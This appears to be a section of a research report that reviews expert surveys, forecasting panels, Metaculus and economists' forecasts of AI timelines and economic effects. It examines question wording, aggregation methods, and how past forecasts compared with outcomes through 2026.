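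The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier with each new survey. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would revise now. Three moves in the same direction are therefore a reason to suspect that the forecasts have been too late, but a weak one, because the first move was one year and the other two may reflect the same burst of progress.

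The newest answers are also old, since respondents gave them in December 2024, two months before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. The Cybernews poll of October 2026 suggests that opinion has kept changing. Besides the 22.3% who thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, according to Playtech. Yet 52.4% also thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is too small, and its definition of AGI too loose, to treat it as a continuation of the earlier surveys.

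### One future, two wordings

The gap between the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) has shrunk from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 56 in the newest one. To the extent that the two terms describe the same state, AI Impacts attributes the gap to how it asks the questions. The two sets of questions differ in more than their definitions.

Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they have a difficult example in mind when they answer about all occupations. Respondents who answer about HLMI don't do this exercise. In 2023, the occupations named were most often in computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, compared with 56 for healthcare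 practitioners and 49 for managers. Perhaps computer scientists know something about how hard their work is to automate, or perhaps most people see the difficulties of their own job best.

The HLMI group is also told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", while the FAOL group is not. This could explain a small gap between the two groups' forecasts, but it could explain a gap of half a century only if researchers thought a disaster for science was quite likely. Based on its tests of the questions, AI Impacts thinks respondents may also have physical work in mind when asked about "occupations" but not "tasks", or may confuse feasibility with adoption.

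The exercise with specific occupations seems the most natural explanation for the later FAOL date, because people can answer a question about "every task" without thinking of a particular job, such as plumbing. If this is right, the HLMI date is earlier than the one researchers would give after some thought. But people who have just thought of the hardest job they know may give it too much weight, so the FAOL date isn't necessarily better.

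### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also tests a much smaller change of wording. Using identical definitions, it asks a random half of respondents when an event will reach stated probabilities, and the other half how likely the event is to have happened after stated numbers of years. The table shows the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting, from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

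| Question | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

Respondents put a 50% chance of HLMI twice as far away when the question supplies the years. The fitted and averaged curves also show this, reaching 50% in 34 years with that wording and 17 with the other. AI Impacts doesn't know which wording gives more accurate answers and weights them equally.

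The effect is just as large for a 25-year window. Interpolating between the median answers gives about a 60% chance of HLMI within 25 years when AI Impacts asked for years, and about 35% when it asked for probabilities. For FAOL, both wordings give less than 10%. These questions are arguably the same, yet answers from one community of researchers in the same month ranged from under 10% to about 60%.

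Disagreement between people can't account for this, because AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random and the groups were large. Someone with a settled distribution who thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving within 20 years would answer "20 years" when asked for the number of years and "50%" when asked for the probability. The median answer to the probability question was 30%. Many respondents probably don't have a settled distribution. They have a vague sense that HLMI is fairly near or rather far off, and they turn it into numbers on the spot, influenced by the numbers in the question.

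The wording could affect the answers because respondents who must name the year by which HLMI is 90% likely have to accept that it will almost certainly come, while those asked about 10, 20 and 40 years can give a low probability for each. Adamczewski notes that purists might call expert opinion on the subject "undefined or unstable", but he thinks that useful results still require pooling the answers.

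The answers do, however, show that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner. In 2023, even the wording that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the 37 years from the two wordings combined in 2022. The questions were the same in both years, so a change that large reflects a real change in opinion. The surveys are therefore better evidence of this shift than of any particular date.

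Researchers also seem unaware of how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much their view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot". Yet when respondents estimated the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 4% to 75%.

### How much the analysis matters

Adamczewski reran the analysis of the 2023 data with different choices at each step to see how much the published results depended on the way AI Impacts had processed the answers.

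Adamczewski first examined the gamma distribution fitted to each respondent's three answers. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three answers exactly. In more than 15% of cases the fit was extremely poor. One respondent put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1. When Adamczewski used flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

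The choice between mean and median matters more. If three respondents put the chance of HLMI by some early year at 1%, 10% and 90%, the median is 10%, but the one confident person pulls the mean up to 34%. If they put the chance by a much later year at 30%, 95% and 99%, the median is 95%, but the one doubter pulls the mean down to 75%. A forecast based on medians starts lower, rises faster and ends higher than one based on means. Adamczewski uses the median, mainly for convenience, and has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

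He also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considers them two wordings of one question. The table compares his preferred version with his recalculation of the original ones. His recalculated FAOL median differs slightly from the published 2116.

| Version of the 2023 forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
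| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% dates are 63 years apart, but all three versions give at least a 20% chance of machines able to do all human work by 2051, and none reaches 80% before 2100. The 2023 answers therefore don't support calling such machines either very unlikely or nearly certain by 2051.

The newest survey implies slightly higher figures. If its curves have the same shape as those from 2023 and are only shifted earlier, they give about a 60% chance of HLMI by 2051 and a little over 20% for FAOL. These are rough interpolations, and citing either figure alone would be misleading.

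People mostly quote the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found that six gave a date only for HLMI, one gave dates for both HLMI and FAOL, and the rest gave neither. *2022 AI expert survey results*, the forum post that announced the previous survey, says that its headline forecast "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

Respondents also disagree widely whichever of these choices is made. In Adamczewski's pooled version, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and a quarter gave more than 60%. The published charts can hide this because the narrow band around the average curve covers only sampling error. A band containing 95% of the individual forecasts would fill almost the whole chart. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so an average near the middle describes very few people's views.

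### Good and bad outcomes

In 2023, AI Impacts asked survey respondents to suppose that HLMI exists and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The mean answers in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* were 23% for "extremely good", 29% for "on balance good", 21% for "more or less neutral", 18% for "on balance bad" and 9% for "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

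The two extremes together received about a third of the probability. The question was about how good or bad AI's overall effect would be, not how large, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance that AI matters as much as nuclear weapons. A person who thinks that nuclear deterrence has prevented wars might judge nuclear weapons neutral on balance, even though their effects have been large. Similarly, AI that could do every job might change nearly everything and leave humanity neither better nor worse off overall.

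In the newest survey, respondents gave a median chance of 10%, and a mean of 18.3%, that future AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median a year earlier was 5%. Because people answer such questions in round numbers, a small shift in responses can double the median. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave 10% or more, so a few more low answers would have put the median below 10%. The general version of the question has no deadline, so none of these figures can be used directly in a forecast for 2051.

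Critics think the surveys overstate the danger, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Many suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take part. AI Impacts has a fairly good reply for 2023. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall. It is therefore unlikely that people strongly worried about AI produced the result, but we still don't know whether people who have barely considered the question are good at answering it.

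The spread of answers is again more informative than the median. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a bit too far, since three quarters of the respondents put the risk at 1% or more, which is a lot for an outcome like extinction. But many researchers think AI will probably go well, while many others see a one-in-four chance that it ends in catastrophe.

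Respondents worry more about what people will do with AI than about AI acting by itself. 83% thought the spread of false information over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. Around 70% said the same about dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 46% said it about powerful AI systems with badly set goals. Much of what they fear doesn't require high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so it could happen well before the dates they forecast for HLMI.

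### A test against events

Most of these forecasts are about dates too distant to check, but one seems to have been tested early. AI Impacts asks when AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In 2023, the combined forecast was an even chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median estimate in the newest survey was about 2054.

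In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI claimed that an AI model had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In October it published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, with claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Todd wrote on 24 October that the Navier–Stokes result had not been formally validated and that validation could take several years. Many of the October manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI warns that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Even when there is a Lean proof, mathematicians must confirm that the statement the computer checked matches the problem they wanted solved.

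If the September claim holds, the event came about 28 years before the median date. That doesn't by itself prove the forecast unreasonable. A gamma curve with a 30-year median and the same shape as in the worked example gives the event about a 2% chance of happening within the first two years. The average chance across respondents was probably higher, since a few always expect things soon. The 2023 survey also had 39 such tasks. If each independently had a 2% chance of being achieved that early, the chance of at least one would be about even, and people naturally talk about the one that happened.

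In 2023, respondents also gave an even chance that AI could prove theorems worthy of today's top mathematics journals by about 2045. That is a much lower bar than solving a Millennium Prize problem, and whether AI has met it does not depend on any single proof, so an error in this less famous forecast is harder to excuse. If even a small share of the October results are correct and important, respondents were wrong by almost two decades. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were also divided on the harder problem. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

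It is less clear how much this should change the HLMI date. HLMI includes physical work, and a proof about fluids does not bring robots closer to wiring a new house, which respondents in 2023 expected to be 17 years away. But the newest forecasts are in an odd order, with HLMI in 2042 and the mathematics problem 12 years later. Both dates could be right, since a machine better than every mathematician might still need years to solve a problem that has defeated them for generations. Still, the order suggests that researchers saw great mathematics as one of the last things AI would manage. If the September proof is right, they misjudged which abilities are hard for AI, and a forecast for "every task" depends on that judgement.

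## Forecasting panels whose predictions can be scored

The researchers who answer AI Impacts' surveys mostly predict events decades away, so it will take decades to learn how accurate their forecasts are. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also includes some questions about events that distant, but many of its questions will have answers within a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute started the panel in June 2025 and surveys it every month, in rounds called waves.

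*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three waves. The institute began with 339 experts in computer science, economics, the AI industry and public policy, chosen as the kind of people policymakers would consult. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, most of whom ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. On many questions, panelists give a range as well as a best guess. They also explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

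From the ranges, Murphy and colleagues calculated that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. So even if we knew which expert to trust, about half of the uncertainty would typically remain. Forecasts differed little by field. Economists and computer scientists gave similar forecasts when this panel asked them identical questions, though they often seem to disagree about AI in public.

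### The nearest measured answer to the nuclear question

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel how likely AI was to reach each level of Silver's Technological Richter Scale by the end of 2040. The table shows the average answers.

| Group | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 31.5% |

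Silver puts nuclear weapons at level 9, so the forecasts in the last column come closest to a measured answer on nuclear-scale change. In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the experts gave level 9 or above a 32% chance. Since then, forecasts have moved mostly towards level 8. Among experts who took part in both waves, the share who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

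Individual answers changed more than the averages did. Among people who answered both times, about a quarter moved by more than one full level in nine months (15% up and 11% down), and each level is supposed to mean ten times the impact of the one below it. Like the researchers whose answers to AI Impacts changed with the wording of the questions, many panelists probably don't have a settled view.

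The panelists' question does not mention nuclear weapons. Its examples are agriculture, the wheel and the Industrial Revolution for level 9, and the rise of humans for level 10. Someone who thought AI would matter as much as nuclear weapons but less than the Industrial Revolution might well have chosen level 8. The question also asks about AI's "net impact on human society", which suggests effects that have already happened. A panelist who expected a few governments to have terrifying but unused AI weapons in 2040 could reasonably have answered 7 or 8. For both reasons, 35% is more likely to be too low than too high as an estimate of nuclear-sized change, at least if the experts' judgement of AI itself is sound.

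The deadline is also eleven years too early for this question. If the chance of reaching level 9 or above were the same every year, 35% by the end of 2040 would grow to about 53% by the end of 2051. That figure is an extrapolation, not one any panelist gave. People who expect AI either to transform the world soon or to stall would put less probability on the 2040s, and people who expect slow adoption would put more.

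Little of the 35% seems to be about disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites a later wave in which experts thought an AI-related catastrophe was only 0.3% likely by 2030 and 2% likely by 2050. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study by MIT researchers in which another panel, of 272 experts, judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. But that panel's definition of catastrophe included losses above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Such a loose definition could explain much of the gap, though the two panels may also hold different views.

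Although the institute emphasizes scoring, it will never score answers to the Richter Scale question. Murphy and colleagues call the question "inherently subjective" and instead offered $200 prizes for the most thoughtful written explanations.

### From a conditional date to an unconditional one

The same wave included the institute's question about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The headline date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so multiplying each probability based on this assumption by 80% gives the probability without it.

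| By the year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance is 80% of the conditional chance, so it reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the unconditional median at about 2057 or 2058. The overall chance by the end of 2051 is about 41%. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047.

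Multiplying group medians gives only an approximate answer. Suppose one of three experts, Alice, thinks AGI is 90% likely to come this century but, if it does, only 10% likely to come by 2050. Bob's figures are 80% and 90%, and Carol's are 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own figures gives chances of 9%, 72% and 15% by 2050, with a median of 15%. Multiplying the medians would be exact if the people most confident that AGI will come also expected it soonest. That is probably true of many panelists but surely not all, so finding the panel's exact median would require multiplying each person's answers separately.

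Together with the Richter Scale answers, these figures suggest that experts think AI could be a level 9 technology without reaching AGI. The overall chance of AGI by 2040 is about 22% in these forecasts, well below the 35% for level 9 or above. Part of the difference may arise because the institute reported averages for one question and medians for the other, and a few very confident people can pull an average up. Still, waiting for AGI may mean waiting too long, because the institute's strict definition requires superiority in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas upsetting the military balance might take only a few abilities.

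### A share of people that looked like a probability

Forecasts on the AGI question will be scored against what panelists say in the future. The institute uses this method to score forecasts when no outside measurement could settle a question. It works well only if everyone remembers that panelists are predicting people's opinions, which the institute got wrong in the first LEAP report.

In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels, outperforms every freelance software engineer and does years of research in months or less. The institute plans to ask the panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches reality. In 2025, it asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, and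 the original report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A share of people is not a probability. An expert who felt certain that 23% of the panel would say "rapid" and 77% would say something else would give that answer, even though the expert thought there was no chance of a majority for "rapid". The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows with an example that the two can also differ for people who trust the panel. Suppose an expert believes that:

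1. Rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and if it does, 90% of the panel will recognise it.
2. Otherwise, 20% of the panel will say "rapid" anyway.

The expected share of the panel is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. According to titotal, the institute scores these answers by squared error, which makes the expected share the best answer. A rational expert with a 23% belief should therefore have written 36%. If the institute scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two results. Few people would work out in the middle of a survey how the scoring rule changes the best answer.

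After an exchange with titotal and with Yarrow Bouchard, who had first spotted the problem, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't establish what respondents meant. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question, and if the report's own writers confused the two questions, other respondents probably did too. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, replied that the report's main findings rest on several pieces of evidence and don't depend on this item. That seems fair, although titotal points out that it was among the few questions about AI progress in general. titotal suggests asking people directly for the chance of rapid progress, even though the answers can't be scored, and adding a scorable question about the panel.

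Bouchard also thinks the scenarios biased the answers, because even the slow one is ambitious. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. Bouchard put the chance of such abilities by the end of 2030 below one in a thousand. The programming part, though not the robots, already looks much less far-fetched, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tidier tasks. Because each scenario combines many abilities, a panelist who expected superb software but clumsy robots had no option that fitted.

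The AGI question avoids the mix-up because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But the answer is still a forecast of a vote, and people in 2026 already disagree about whether AGI exists.

### The record so far

In October 2026, Todd, a LEAP panelist since August 2025, compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened. He concluded that superforecasters, the public and experts had all underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months, though experts by less than the other two groups. The table combines his figures with the panel's published medians.

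| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above most panelists) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task that AI completes with 80% success, on METR's measure | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
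| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work that people do with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |

The panel's worst miss was in mathematics. When it answered in 2025, the best model had solved 19% of the problems, and fewer than a quarter of experts expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030. AI passed that level four years before that date. If Epoch AI changes the test, the institute's rules require the official result to use the original problems. The official result could therefore differ somewhat from Todd's figure, but probably not by enough to make the forecasts accurate.

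The last row is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it appears. Murphy and colleagues told panelists that AI was assisting with 2% of work hours in late 2024, based on an early version of a study. The estimate in a later version was about 4.1%. Panelists who predicted 4% for the end of 2025 expected the share to double. If the 5.7% comes from comparable data, the share actually grew by about 40%, so these panelists overestimated the growth even though their forecast of the level was too low.

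Todd also explains why he underestimated progress himself. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also assumed that test scores would rise in a straight line. When a score is low, doubling it from 2% to 4% may take about as much progress as doubling it from 10% to 20%, so people who expect steady gains of two points a year will make forecasts that are far too low.

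Not all forecasts were too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines another survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was nearly exact (40% against a result of 40.7%). Its forecasts were a bit low for office tasks on a computer (60% against 72.6%) and 20 points too low for a set of hacking challenges. Perhaps forecasting one year ahead is easier, because an error in the growth rate has less time to compound.

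In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* scores the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that this would happen by then, and experts had given 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. These are bad results, but they are closer to one mistake than four, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four.

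The forecasters weren't generally pessimistic about technology. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. An earlier analysis, published by Open Philanthropy, found a similar split in an AI tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters there underestimated progress on tests but overestimated other indicators, such as the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

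That split matters for the Richter Scale question because the question is about impact. Todd says that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. So the panel has underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve but has been roughly right about its economic effects. The mathematics results are a good reason to move the panel's AGI dates earlier, but a weaker reason to raise its 35% for level 9. However, people who expect enormous effects in the 2030s also expected few by 2026, so the correct forecasts about jobs and output don't yet favour either side.

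Some of the panel's newer forecasts still look slow. In the spring of 2026, the median expert thought AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Claude Mythos Preview achieved 3 hours 6 minutes, which is about 1.4 doublings short of eight hours. AI would reach eight hours in October 2026 if task length doubled every four months, or in early 2027 at METR's slowest long-run rate. The experts' date therefore makes sense only if they expect a sharp slowdown or doubt that METR, which has nearly run out of long tasks, will be able to measure performance on eight-hour tasks.

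Scoring rules can also make a bad forecast look good. The institute will count a Millennium Prize problem as solved with AI only when the Clay Mathematics Institute confirms it. Todd gave this a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and now calls his estimate woefully wrong. But if mathematicians need several years to check OpenAI's claimed solution, the question may resolve to "no" for 2027 even if the proof is correct. The people who gave AI almost no chance of solving a problem by then would score best.

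### Company leaders

According to Todd, the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and almost no one else was. He suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, reports worse results. By September 2026 the site had settled five prominent predictions and judged that only one, the mathematics gold medal, had come true. Three of the four misses came from company heads. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Sam Altman of OpenAI had predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. Five predictions are a very small sample, and the site picks those that attracted the most attention, which are likely to be the boldest.

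The two findings are compatible, because in the ledger a forecast that comes true a year late is a miss, while Todd measures the delay. His rule multiplies the time to a deadline by between one and three. For a claim in 2026 that AGI will arrive by 2030, that gives a date between 2030 and 2038, well before 2051. But the factor comes from a short period of fast progress in software. In the discussion under *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader recalls that Musk said nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. Tripling the time in his 2015 forecast would have moved the date only to 2018.

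### An open forecasting site

Anyone can make predictions on Metaculus, and the site combines them. Its list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026 showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second date is about 25 years earlier than the LEAP experts' unconditional median.

Much of this gap could come from the definitions. The Metaculus criteria, as copied on the Longterm Wiki, include passing a demanding Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell the machine from a person, and assembling a detailed model car from written instructions. One successful demonstration of each is enough. LEAP requires no robotics, but it does require a product, sold at a limited price, that outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation. A laboratory could meet the Metaculus standard years before any company met LEAP's, or a product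 could meet LEAP's standard while robots still couldn't assemble the car. The forecasters also differ, and people who choose to predict AI in their spare time may expect more from it.

Metaculus medians have moved both earlier and later, while AI Impacts' date for high-level machine intelligence has only moved earlier. Movement in both directions is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that the current median is right.

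### What a good record says about 2051

The best-known evidence for superforecasters covers periods of less than a year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Even if this fivefold advantage held over much longer periods, which is a big assumption, superforecasters looking 25 years ahead would do only as well as ordinary forecasters looking five years ahead.

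Crowds of forecasters have a good record over somewhat longer periods. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), an analysis of about a million settled questions from four platforms found that events happened about as often as the crowds predicted. The forecasts were made hours to years ahead, and those on some of the most consequential subjects were systematically biased. If crowds are also biased about AI tests, as the results since 2022 suggest, their good average across all subjects gives little reason to trust their forecasts about AI.

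The 2022 tournament allowed a more direct check, because the same people had made both short-range forecasts and estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people's short-range forecasts were and how worried they were about the long run. The most accurate forecasters therefore can't settle the argument, because they disagree about the long run as much as everyone else. Short-range skill may still be useful for distant questions, since 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill and nobody yet knows which views about 2100 are right.

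The tournament also gives a reason to combine forecasts, because the group's median was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Even the median, though, did not beat a simple formula that extended past trends. It is hard to know which trend to extend for AI in 2051, since test scores point to dramatic change within a few years, whereas economic growth has been nearly steady for two centuries.

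In the discussion of his earlier article, Todd had already given reasons to discount superforecasters. Their 2022 forecasts came before ChatGPT, they made large errors about computing power, and they earned their title on near-term political questions. These are good objections to the 2022 forecasts, but they apply less to the 2026 ones, in which superforecasters expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do.

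Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a deeper objection in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. Weather forecasts deserve trust because forecasters have tested their methods many times, but nobody has a tested method for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, so a number can make a vague fear look like a measurement. Narayanan isn't against numerical forecasts in general, since he advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. But estimates of the chance of level 9 by 2051 have the same weakness as estimates of the chance of extinction, because no one has a set of similar cases on which to test their judgement. Governments still have to decide how much to prepare, and a decision to do nothing also implies a guess about the odds. A number is useful for making that guess explicit and comparing it with other people's,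 as long as nobody treats it as being as reliable as a weather forecast.

AI systems might eventually make better forecasts than people. In September 2026, one won a seasonal competition on Metaculus for the first time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly their accuracy falls on unusual ones. Developers can test their systems on past events by giving them only the information available at the time. Testing a 25-year forecast this way would require a model whose training data stopped 25 years ago, because more recent data would include what happened.

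More of the 2022 tournament's questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. The 2030 results will test forecasts made eight years ahead, about a third of the 25-year period this report considers.

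## Economists' forecasts and financial markets

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has so far underestimated AI's abilities but not its effect on the economy. Researchers have asked economists what future effect they expect and have tried to infer investors' expectations from how they invest.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of invited experts finished it, and the economists who did were younger and less often cited than those who didn't.

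Respondents forecast the US economy overall, then under each of three scenarios for AI's abilities by 2030. The scenarios were similar to those the institute's own panel had read. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including research. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, but firms need not have adopted it yet. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

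The table shows the median forecasts. The labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was about 62% at the time of the survey.

| Group | Yearly growth 2045–49, overall | Yearly growth 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation in 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55% |
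| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

The US economy grew by about 2.4% a year between 2021 and 2025, so the economists' overall forecast is close to the recent rate. Even with rapid AI progress, they expect annual growth to be only one percentage point higher. By 2050 that would make the economy 25% larger than in the overall forecast, which is roughly how much it has grown since 2016. Growth would still be a little slower than the 4.1% a year of the post-war boom, and far below the 30% a year that some writers call explosive.

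The forecasts for jobs are more dramatic. Labor force participation is forecast to fall to 55% in that scenario, and Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or about ten million jobs, to AI and the rest to demographics and other trends. But the economists expect unemployment of only 6%, so they must think most people who lose their jobs will stop looking for work.

### Fast AI and modest growth

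If the economists are right, machines could outperform people at most tasks by 2030 and, by 2050, have added about as much to growth as the post-war boom did. In economic terms, that sounds like level 8 on Silver's scale. On that view, someone who knew that AGI would arrive in 2030 still wouldn't know whether AI would reach level 9 by 2051.

Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030. Disagreement about what AI would do to the economy in a given scenario accounts for 16% of it, and disagreement about which scenario is likely accounts for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest is uncertainty within each economist's own forecast. Some of the 16% may be disagreement about AI itself, because two economists can read the "rapid" scenario and imagine different AI capabilities.

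Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow, uneven adoption, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, and problems that have little to do with AI, such as trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration. Some thought rapid AI progress could itself hold back growth if many people left the workforce or societies became unstable.

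These are good reasons to expect little by 2030, but they are weaker for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to adopt AI that is as cheap and reliable as a person. If electricity is the right comparison, the gains would start to appear after about twenty years. But AI in the rapid scenario also does research, which electricity could not do. Theoretical models differ enormously on how much AI would raise productivity growth. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year in the near term, and a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI. Acemoglu assumes that AI can profitably take over only a small part of what people do, whereas Korinek assumes it can take over nearly all of it.

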